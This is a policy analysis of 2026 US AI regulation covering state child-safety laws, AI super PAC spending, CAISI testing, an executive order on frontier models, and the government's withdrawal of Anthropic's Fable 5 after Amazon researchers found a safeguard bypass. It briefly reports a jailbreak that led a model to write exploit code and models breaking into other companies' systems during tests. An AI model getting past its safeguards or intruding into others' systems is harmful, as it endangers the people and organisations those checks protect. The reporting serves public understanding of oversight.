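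| | SB 243 (signed 2025) | AB 1064 (vetoed 2025) | SB 1119 (signed 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Have a protocol for suicidal content, give warnings and suggest breaks | Don't offer minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably do specified harm | Assess risks, set protective defaults, take reasonable measures against harmful replies, undergo audits |
| What creates liability | A violation that injures someone | Offering such a chatbot to minors | A violation, with family lawsuits only over some duties and only if a child suffers actual harm |
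| OpenAI's position | Proposed an initiative that Padilla said would freeze the protections in place | Lobbied against it, according to its author | Supported it |

### Do companies prefer rules about children?

A common view is that AI companies accept child protection more readily than rules on frontier safety, and OpenAI's statements support it. In 2025 the company asked Congress to override state laws on frontier safety but to leave child safety to the states. In July 2026 Lehane still listed youth protection among the subjects on which states should act as "laboratories of democracy".

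This difference makes commercial sense. Parental controls don't delay the launch of a new model or affect adults, who can pay more, and no company wants to tell a legislative committee that it opposes protecting children. But a frontier safety rule can interfere with training and release, which matter most to a developer racing its rivals.

But the view doesn't fit everything companies did. Microsoft and Meta wanted a moratorium that had no adequate exception for child safety until Blackburn demanded one. OpenAI fought AB 1064, and the trade associations resisted SB 1119. OpenAI also came to support frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, including Illinois's audits. By 2026 it was accepting much the same duties for child safety and frontier safety: publishing a policy, assessing the risks, reporting serious incidents and allowing audits. It had also opposed bills in both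 areas that would have kept a product off the market because of what it might do.

So the kind of duty a law imposes seems to predict OpenAI's position better than the law's subject does. OpenAI accepts duties it can meet with procedures it already has or can build, and objects when a law bans the product or lets the state judge whether the product is safe enough. This might also explain OpenAI's silence about a proposal in Florida. The Next Web reports that the state's attorney general wanted criminal sanctions for AI companies and the power to suspend them from operating there. But silence is weak evidence, and OpenAI may still be considering the proposal.

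Lawsuits fit this pattern less well. SB 53, California's frontier safety law, relies on the Attorney General to seek penalties, while SB 1119 also lets families sue. Under the July draft of SB 1119, public prosecutors could have sought up to $5,000 per child for each negligent violation, so one careless default setting that affected 10,000 children could have cost a company $50 million. For a model just above SB 1047's cost threshold, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been a fifth of that. OpenAI nevertheless supported the final child safety law.

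It may have calculated that the new right to sue would change little, because families were already suing under ordinary product liability law. In Garcia's case, a Florida judge refused to dismiss the claim on free speech grounds, and the parties later settled. The lawsuits also got results before the legislature did. Character.AI banned minors and OpenAI introduced parental controls after being sued. A company that faces such claims anyway may prefer a statute that specifies which precautions to take.

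### Whose money went into the elections

OpenAI's president helped fund a campaign against state laws while the company was endorsing some in California. The campaign ran mainly through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give the money to candidates. The network wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its rival, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards. Both networks supported candidates from both parties.

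The two groups differ less than their advertising suggests. An article republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu, a Democratic congressman, reports that both support some guardrails and want to protect children online. They disagree most about preemption.

News reports often describe the contest as OpenAI against Anthropic, but most of the big sums linked to OpenAI came from individuals:

| Source of the money | Recipient | Amount | Use in elections |
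|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, co-founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million each | Yes |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | Leading the Future | Among its biggest donors | Yes |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Public First | $1 million | Yes |
| Anthropic, the company | Public First Action, a related non-profit | $40 million | Prohibited |
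| Anthropic's employees | AnthroPAC, which gives directly to candidates | Up to $5,000 per person a year | Yes |

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives the sums for Leading the Future, and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives Amodei's. *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes the employees' committee. Meta instead put company money into its own committees, including the American Technology Excellence Project, which concentrate on state elections. These elections are a sensible target for Meta because it dislikes state laws and has seen Congress fail to override them.

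Anthropic gave its $40 million in two equal parts, in February and July 2026. Anthropic (2026) wrote that Public First Action could use the money for public education and policy work but not to influence the election of any candidate. The restriction matters less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for an organisation's policy work, the organisation can spend more of its other donations on elections. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and only $20 million of that came from Anthropic.

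Brockman's donations are different, since he can spend his own money as he likes and OpenAI's policy staff were supporting state bills that his super PAC's allies disliked. Still, legislators could hardly ignore that OpenAI's president was funding attacks on people who wrote laws about the company, and OpenAI benefited from that pressure whether or not it wanted it.

Leading the Future was the larger and less transparent network. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that it said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. According to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the network had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog group says breaks federal disclosure rules.

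### What the spending achieved

The Leading the Future and Public First networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, more than two-fifths of it for or against Alex Bores. Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to oppose him and Public First spent about $15 million to support him, according to Stan. He lost to Micah Lasher in June.

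Leading the Future could count this as a success, but the side that spent less won, so the money may not have decided the race. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat went to someone whose views on the subject were broadly similar to Bores's. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had drawn more attention to AI as a political issue, which his opponents would not have wanted.

Elsewhere the ads often barely mentioned AI. In a Texas primary, Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 on an ad that praised Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" and referred only to technology investment to "defeat China", as The Texas Tribune (2026) reports. Gober won the nomination. Such an ad can earn a future congressman's gratitude, but his win isn't evidence that voters want light regulation of AI.

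After the primaries, the AI networks spent more cautiously. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and thought they had noticed how unpopular AI had become, especially its data centres. The general election results supported that explanation. The most that Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for senator in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

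AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle. Their record is easy to confuse with that of cryptocurrency companies, which spent $170 million of the two industries' combined $250 million (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Together, the two industries backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races called (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*), but crypto's biggest losses had little to do with AI.

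Most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported in close races lost, so the results seem to reflect a bad year for Republicans at least as much as voters' views on AI policy. Public First went too far in calling the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

Leading the Future's strategy depends more on scaring legislators than on winning any particular seat. If legislators believe that writing an AI law will bring millions of dollars in attack ads, they may not write one. Bores's defeat might still scare some of them, but Fiefia's victory in Utah and Andrews's in South Carolina show that candidates can use the industry's spending as an argument against their opponents. Altman seemed to agree in October, when he said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election.

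## April–August 2026: Washington moves from agreements to orders

During the spring primaries, while Leading the Future was campaigning for a single set of national AI rules, the federal government had no binding rules for frontier models and relied on CAISI's voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. By July the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models and persuaded OpenAI to limit a launch, although Congress had passed no law giving it power over releases.

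### Why Mythos alarmed officials

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not plan to release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes thousands of serious flaws the model had found, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another flaw, in widely used video software, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

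Anthropic gave the model to partners including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It wanted them to repair their systems before attackers got a similar model. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model sound unique, but outsiders could check the flaws it reported in all three programs, because the maintainers had patched them by the time of the announcement.

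Mythos had already found ways into software that banks and government offices use every day, whereas earlier warnings had often been about what some later model might do. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about the financial sector, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was receptive to his concerns. Hacking was also one of the "demonstrable risks" in CAISI's instructions, so officials could take it seriously without returning to the Biden administration's language about safety.

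Anthropic was an awkward source for the warning. The company had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a "supply chain risk". Yet the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using Mythos Preview.

### A director for four days

The quarrel soon affected CAISI's leadership. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead the institute, then almost immediately replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

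Accounts of what happened differ. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that Burns was still going through the hiring formalities when the department decided to "move in a different direction". Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* says he was reportedly pushed out after four days in the job. According to a Washington Post report summarised by MeriTalk, the White House removed him once it realised he had worked for Anthropic. Only the Post's version gives a reason, and it fits the quarrel, though it is odd that nobody had noticed his most recent employer earlier.

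The concern behind such a removal is fair, because a tester who comes from a company may go easy on it. People also move the other way. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, has since joined Anthropic, according to Insurance Journal. But a rule against conflicts of interest would also have applied to Burns's time at OpenAI, and none of these accounts suggests that anyone objected to that. Such a rule could also exclude many of the people who know how to test a frontier model, since they learned it by working for a frontier developer.

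### The May agreements

On 5 May, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. This left Meta as the only one of the six large American developers without an announced agreement. Microsoft said it would help build shared datasets and procedures for testing its models. Google declined to comment to Insurance Journal, and xAI did not reply.

Like the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, the new agreements cover joint research and testing before and after release. According to NIST, CAISI had renegotiated those earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the White House's AI plan.

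NIST did not explain what had changed, and its announcement omits the same details as the 2024 one, such as how long testers get with a model. The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* reports that the Commerce Department then deleted a webpage about the three new agreements without explanation.

The announcement's figure of more than 40 completed evaluations is also hard to interpret, because NIST disclosed neither the models nor the results. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, later praised CAISI's public work and cited two evaluations, both of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI can test them without the company's permission, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic can respond to a harsh report by withholding their next model.

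### Lobbying over the draft order

By early May the White House was considering an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Under a draft, the government would ask developers to share their most advanced models with it up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign the order at a ceremony with technology executives on 21 May, but he called it off a few hours beforehand.

Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and David Sacks spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Sacks had left his post as the White House's AI chief in March but still advised the president. One source said Sacks "hated" the draft order and Trump "just hates regulation". Trump said he didn't want anything to get in the way of the American lead over China.

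This is decent evidence that Sacks helped stop the draft. The evidence about Musk and Zuckerberg is weaker, because Axios did not learn what either of them told Trump, and their companies did not respond to its questions. xAI had agreed to CAISI's testing only two weeks earlier, so Musk probably didn't object to testing itself. People in the industry questioned why the draft gave the Treasury a leading role in finding security flaws, and whether a company that had given its model to Washington could still share it with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests.

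Trump approved a revised version on Monday 1 June and signed it on 2 June. The Federal Register published it on 5 June. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with cutting the period to 30 days and keeping the scheme voluntary when others wanted to make it mandatory. He and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council also pushed for a clause against licensing. A WIRED story, available online as the University of Georgia's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, found few substantive changes apart from the shorter period. The two reports are compatible because the earlier draft was already voluntary. The lobbying mainly shortened the testers' time with each model, by up to 60 days.

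### How Executive Order 14409 works

In the opening section, Trump credits American success in AI partly to the fact that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The procedure for frontier models comes later in the text, which is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026):

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. They also set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Trump gave them 60 days.
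2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that threshold.
3. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
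5. The government and the developer choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, such as banks and hospitals.

Several news reports described this as 30 days before the public release. Under the order's wording, the government gets access before the partners do, so the public may have to wait considerably longer. "Up to" also makes 30 days a maximum, so a developer that offered the government three days would still be following the order.

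Keeping the test secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold is sensible. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. That slightly overstates the director's control, since two other agencies help set the standard, but Liu is right that no outside expert can catch a mistake. She suggests that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money, should check the assessments.

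She also points out that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. This matters commercially as well as for security, because a bank with early access to the best hacking model can repair its systems weeks before its competitors. Other banks would benefit from knowing how to qualify.

The order is also narrow because its threshold depends only on a model's hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a biological virus, or one that harmed teenagers, would not qualify on those grounds. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that developers can decline to take part, that 30 days may be too short to find some risks, and that the order provides no new money.

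CAISI, which had been testing unreleased models for almost two years, doesn't appear in the text. Its parent, NIST, is only one of the bodies that the three lead agencies must consult.

The clause that Sacks and Baasch wanted bars reading the section as authorising mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Officials therefore can't use the order itself as the legal basis for a licence. The clause leaves the government's existing powers under other laws intact, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

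### CAISI stops publishing

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes the pause as part of a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

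Some caution made sense, because a detailed public report on a model's hacking abilities could help attackers and might reveal where the classified threshold lay. But the reported pause covered CAISI's reviews in general, including its work on Chinese models, which the administration had good reason to publicize.

Senator Budd made roughly this argument in a letter of 26 June to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He wrote that CAISI's findings on DeepSeek helped American businesses avoid unsafe products, and he asked the White House to let the institute publish its research "to the extent possible".

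The pause removed a source of both embarrassment and credibility for American developers. Before June, a company could hope that CAISI would confirm its account of its own safeguards. Anthropic would soon have benefited from such confirmation.

### The order to withdraw Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on the day of the Wall Street Journal's report. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

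Anthropic said that the US government, AISI, private testers and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic partner that also sold access to its models, then found a way to get Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned Bessent about the findings.

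At 5:21 p.m. the next day, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. As Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains, the company now needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. That included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

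Much of what happened around the letter is disputed, and most of the people describing it are anonymous. The accounts below come from Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* and Anthropic's statements.

| Point in dispute | Administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the bypass? | It opened up the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model | It revealed minor flaws that other public models could also find |
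| Was the release responsible? | Anthropic knew that a jailbreak could happen and released Fable anyway | The government had explicitly approved the release |
| How did Anthropic respond? | It brushed off the government's concerns | It got no details at first, only a request to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes, and never refused to fix anything |
| Had there been earlier trouble? | Anthropic had given a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party access to Mythos | The entity was a global telecoms company, and Anthropic cut off its access without needing a threat |

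Anthropic has better evidence than officials do about how serious the bypass was. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) names eight other models that could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. If that is right, withdrawing Fable did nothing to stop this attack. Officials published no evidence for their claim that the bypass unlocked everything Mythos could do. They might reasonably have worried that one bypass meant there were others, and Anthropic itself thought that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak.

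It is much harder to say who behaved badly on the phone, but a good part of the administration's case was about attitude. An official complained to Axios that Anthropic "took the wrong fork" at every opportunity. A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested the solution might be for everyone to feel "safe, secure and happy", which is not a standard a company can design a safeguard to meet. The administration also had a point, since several sources told Fox Business it had warned Anthropic that this launch would be the first test of the new order.

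Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It wanted Congress to create a transparent process for stopping releases, based on technical facts, and did not object to the government having that power. A White House official told Axios that "our number one priority is innovation but our hands were tied".

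### An export law used on a chatbot

Lutnick had probably used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company by letter that it needs an export licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department often sends such letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular customers in China, but it had never sent one that applied to every foreigner in the world.

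American export rules are a poor legal fit for chatbots. The rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but a chatbot's answers don't exist until someone asks for them. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, the Commerce Department has said that merely potential access doesn't count as a release. A Biden-era rule would have created a category for the weights of advanced models, but the department had rescinded it under Trump in May 2025 as a burden on innovation.

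The procedure was also quick and informal. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported in July.

Anthropic spent the next two weeks working on the problem with the government and Amazon. It trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests from ordinary programmers. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's view of the old safeguards is remarkable, since they had caused the alarm, but Anthropic is the only public source for it.

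Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, engineers to work beside the testers, and a large amount of computing power. It announced these promises in the same post as Fable's return, and they go well beyond its earlier public offers. Nothing in its account shows that officials demanded them in return for lifting the controls.

The most useful result may be a proposed scale for jailbreaks, which Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score each jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires, and how easily other people could find it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first measure. If officials and companies had agreed on such a scale before June, they could at least have focused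 their dispute on how the technique scored.

### OpenAI limits GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still offline. The offices of the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

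OpenAI agreed. On 26 June it released the model to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Sam Altman began his announcement on X with "Bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day.

OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. This argument concerns both innovation and user protection. For example, a hospital that can't use the new model to find its own security flaws is less safe if an attacker has something similar. OpenAI described its decision as voluntary (Fortune, 2026) and said it expected cooperation to be the best route to a wider release. The administration cleared the model for a broad launch on 8 July.

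In 2025 OpenAI offered the federal government voluntary testing in return for relief from state laws. A year later it was letting the White House influence a launch date, and Congress still had not given it that relief.

### CAISI loses another director

Fall resigned on 20 July, after about three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, and an official said the appointment was "always intended to be temporary". In April the department had introduced him simply as the institute's next director. Arvind Raman, who had taken charge of NIST only on 30 June, also became the institute's acting director, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

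Raman took over an institute that had lost influence. In June, Fall had held technical meetings about the Anthropic dispute while Lutnick, Bessent and Cairncross competed over policy. Axios reported that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, and that Bessent's side thought Cairncross lacked urgency. The White House's announcement of Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that Trump had ordered in June, did not list CAISI among the agencies developing it, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*.

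The companies were probably worse off too. CAISI's testers had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic for years and understood their safeguards. In June, a developer that wanted to persuade the government that a jailbreak was minor had to deal with cabinet members, who had many other responsibilities and less reason to know how a minor jailbreak differs from a serious one.

### The unpublished framework

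The 60 days Trump had allowed for the testing scheme ended on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official said the administration had finished the scheme. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the official would not immediately say what the tests measured or how the government would report the results. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) adds that the White House had not said when companies would start using the framework.

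The White House invited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to a meeting on 4 August to discuss the framework. OpenAI and Anthropic had both just disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests, which gave officials a strong argument for testing.

Keeping the test questions secret is easy to defend, but it is hard to see why the rest of the framework needs to be secret. Publishing how many days the testers get, who sees their findings and what happens when they find something bad would not give an attacker any useful information. Smaller developers, state legislators and allied governments all had an interest in knowing these details, and the companies at the meeting presumably learned at least some of them.

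### Is this licensing?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The progressive think tank argues that the government now sets a secret standard, influences who gets a model early and decides when the public can have it, although no single step created this licensing system. Some people on the right agree. On 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as an involuntary preapproval regime in practice. Even Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

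The think tank goes too far when it calls the export controls a stark contradiction of the order's clause on licensing, because that clause limits only what the order authorises. These events also differed from licensing in that no law required OpenAI to wait. The government had used export controls against one company, over one kind of risk, and withdrew them within three weeks.

Still, a company deciding whether to accept a "request" will think about what happened to the last company that displeased the government. OpenAI received its request less than two weeks after Anthropic's models went offline. Nobody outside OpenAI can know how much that influenced its decision, but it would be strange if it had no influence. By July, the federal government had something close to approval power over models about as good at hacking as Mythos, though the system was still voluntary for other developers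 and other dangers.

For companies, this is in some ways worse than licensing. An applicant for a licence usually knows the criteria, can appeal against a refusal, and can rely on an approval. Anthropic had put Fable through government testing and, by its own account, had explicit approval, but it lost the product three days after launch because of a report from another company. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called this "the worst version" of licensing, arbitrary and after the fact.

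It also suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon, which a White House official denied. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 support the denial somewhat, because OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration and still had to limit its launch. But the government sent OpenAI a request beforehand and Anthropic an order afterwards, and it has published no rule explaining the difference. The Center for American Progress also imagines a president secretly giving one party's national committee early access to a model before an election. There is no sign that this has happened, though it would be difficult to find out under an unpublished framework.

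The case for giving the government power to restrict dangerous models is nevertheless stronger than it was in 2024, when the institutes could test a model but nobody had clear authority to act on a frightening result. In June the government took Fable away from the public within hours of deciding that it was dangerous. That decision may well have been wrong, but a later model could be dangerous. The Center for American Progress accepts this, and wants Congress to let a president restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure and a right to go to court. Anthropic asked for a statutory process on the night Fable was withdrawn, and over the summer it and OpenAI each proposed rules for Congress to consider.

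## June–September 2026: the rules companies proposed for themselves

OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal law on 2 June, the day Trump signed his order on frontier models. Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework on 10 June, a day after it released Fable 5 and two days before the government forced it to switch the model off. Both companies asked Congress for binding federal rules for the most capable models, but they disagreed about whether anyone should be able to stop a release.

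### OpenAI's compulsory test

OpenAI wanted CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI would examine what a model could do and how well its safeguards worked, and then recommend changes. The developer would still decide whether to launch, but it would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law for any reason, the developer could launch without penalty.

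This duty would start only once CAISI had enough experts and equipment. OpenAI therefore asked Congress to make the institute permanent, let it hire quickly at competitive pay, and give it access to classified computers. Large developers would also hire an outside auditor every year, protect their model weights, and report serious incidents involving models already in use. Assessors certified by CAISI would periodically check for things that pre-release tests can miss, especially progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

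Sam Altman went to Washington that week to promote the plan. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026), he planned to ask Congress for more money for testing and argue against requiring developers to get approval before a release. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* reports that he met House Speaker Mike Johnson, who afterwards spoke of a "light touch" framework.

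A good argument for withholding the veto is that an official who can block a product can also block it for bad reasons, and the Fable affair soon showed how quickly the government might act on disputed evidence. But without a veto, a developer can read an alarming report and launch anyway. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) writes that disclosure and lawsuits may be enough for most risks but not for the worst ones, because a court can't undo an attack with a biological weapon.

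She also points out that OpenAI never defined "severe risk", although the term determines what companies must test for, which whistleblowers the law protects and when a company is liable. Settling on a definition could take a long time. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the government still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

### Anthropic's power to block

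Anthropic's framework (2026) was much more specific about which companies the law should cover. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Their duties would concern biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and the automation of research that could make the other three worse.

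These developers would publish a report on their overall risks at least every six months and regularly engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, test the company's most capable models, and publish any disagreement with the company's conclusions. Anthropic expected some companies to shop around for a lenient evaluator, so it suggested that government agencies rate the evaluators and assign good ones at random.

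Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay accompanying the framework that it was time to "go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation" (Quartz, 2026). Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) says he wants an agency that could block releases "from Day 1". The framework is more tentative. It offers lawmakers a range of options, including starting with a lighter approach.

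Under the main option, an agency could act against a developer in four situations:

- The developer had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
- The company's own assessment or the evaluator's found that its models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

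The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from releasing further models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. Anthropic also suggested limits on this power. The agency might have to go to court, it could not act on its own opinion of the risk, and it would have to treat equally capable models alike.

The provision on time and access would be new for testers. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5, which might well have counted as a violation under this option.

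| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | The "most capable", with no threshold | Above 10²⁵ operations, from developers above a revenue or spending threshold |
| Who tests | CAISI, plus private assessors it certifies | The developer and an independent evaluator, perhaps a government agency later |
| When outsiders test | Before public release | Regularly, starting within six months of the law |
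| Power to stop a release | None | Several options, including court orders |
| If testers run out of time | The developer may launch | The agency may be able to act against the developer |
| Audits | An outside audit every year | A published outside review of risk reports, and yearly certification by the company |
| Liability | No "blanket safe harbors" | Following the federal rules gives no immunity under state law |
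| State laws | Congress overrides those on the same frontier risks | Congress overrides them only narrowly, and only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework |

Each plan is stricter in a different way. OpenAI's would require a government test before a launch, which Anthropic's framework does not explicitly do, but Anthropic's would let a government act on a bad result.

On liability, both companies said that obeying the rules should not automatically protect them from lawsuits. This was a change for OpenAI, which had earlier supported a state bill to limit liability for catastrophic harm, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. But OpenAI gave only a general principle. Khan notes that a law would also have to specify how careful a developer must be, who can sue, and whether following the rules counts as evidence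 of care.

### Reverse federalism and the House draft

In 2025 OpenAI had sought an exemption from state laws. It now proposed a different route to a single national standard, which it called reverse federalism. States would pass similar laws, Congress would adopt what those laws had in common, and the federal law would then override the states' rules on the same risks. The state laws OpenAI took as models were California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

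This is a better offer than 2025's, because Congress would replace state rules with rules of a similar kind. It would also remove real differences between state laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California's deadline depends on how serious the incident is. But states would be free to experiment only until Congress acted, and OpenAI already wanted them to experiment less. In July Lehane warned against "policy creep" if states went beyond the elements he considered essential.

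Khan worries mainly about timing. Congress can override state laws in a day, but CAISI needs years to develop reliable tests for recursive self-improvement and loss of control, and few auditors are qualified. For a while, companies might face neither state duties nor a working federal system. Congress could avoid this by delaying the override until the federal tests were running, but the blueprint does not require this.

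Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft on 4 June. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* shows that the draft shares much with SB 53, including the revenue threshold, the duty to publish and follow a safety framework, and the deadlines for reporting incidents. Fines could reach $1 million a day, and federal or state attorneys general could ask a court for an injunction.

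The draft goes further than SB 53 on audits. CAISI would license private auditors to check whether a company followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. The second check could catch the weak policies that SB 53 allows. However, nobody could sue the auditors over losses caused by a model they had audited. Auditors might refuse the work without this protection, but it gives them less reason to be thorough. CAISI could still revoke their licences.

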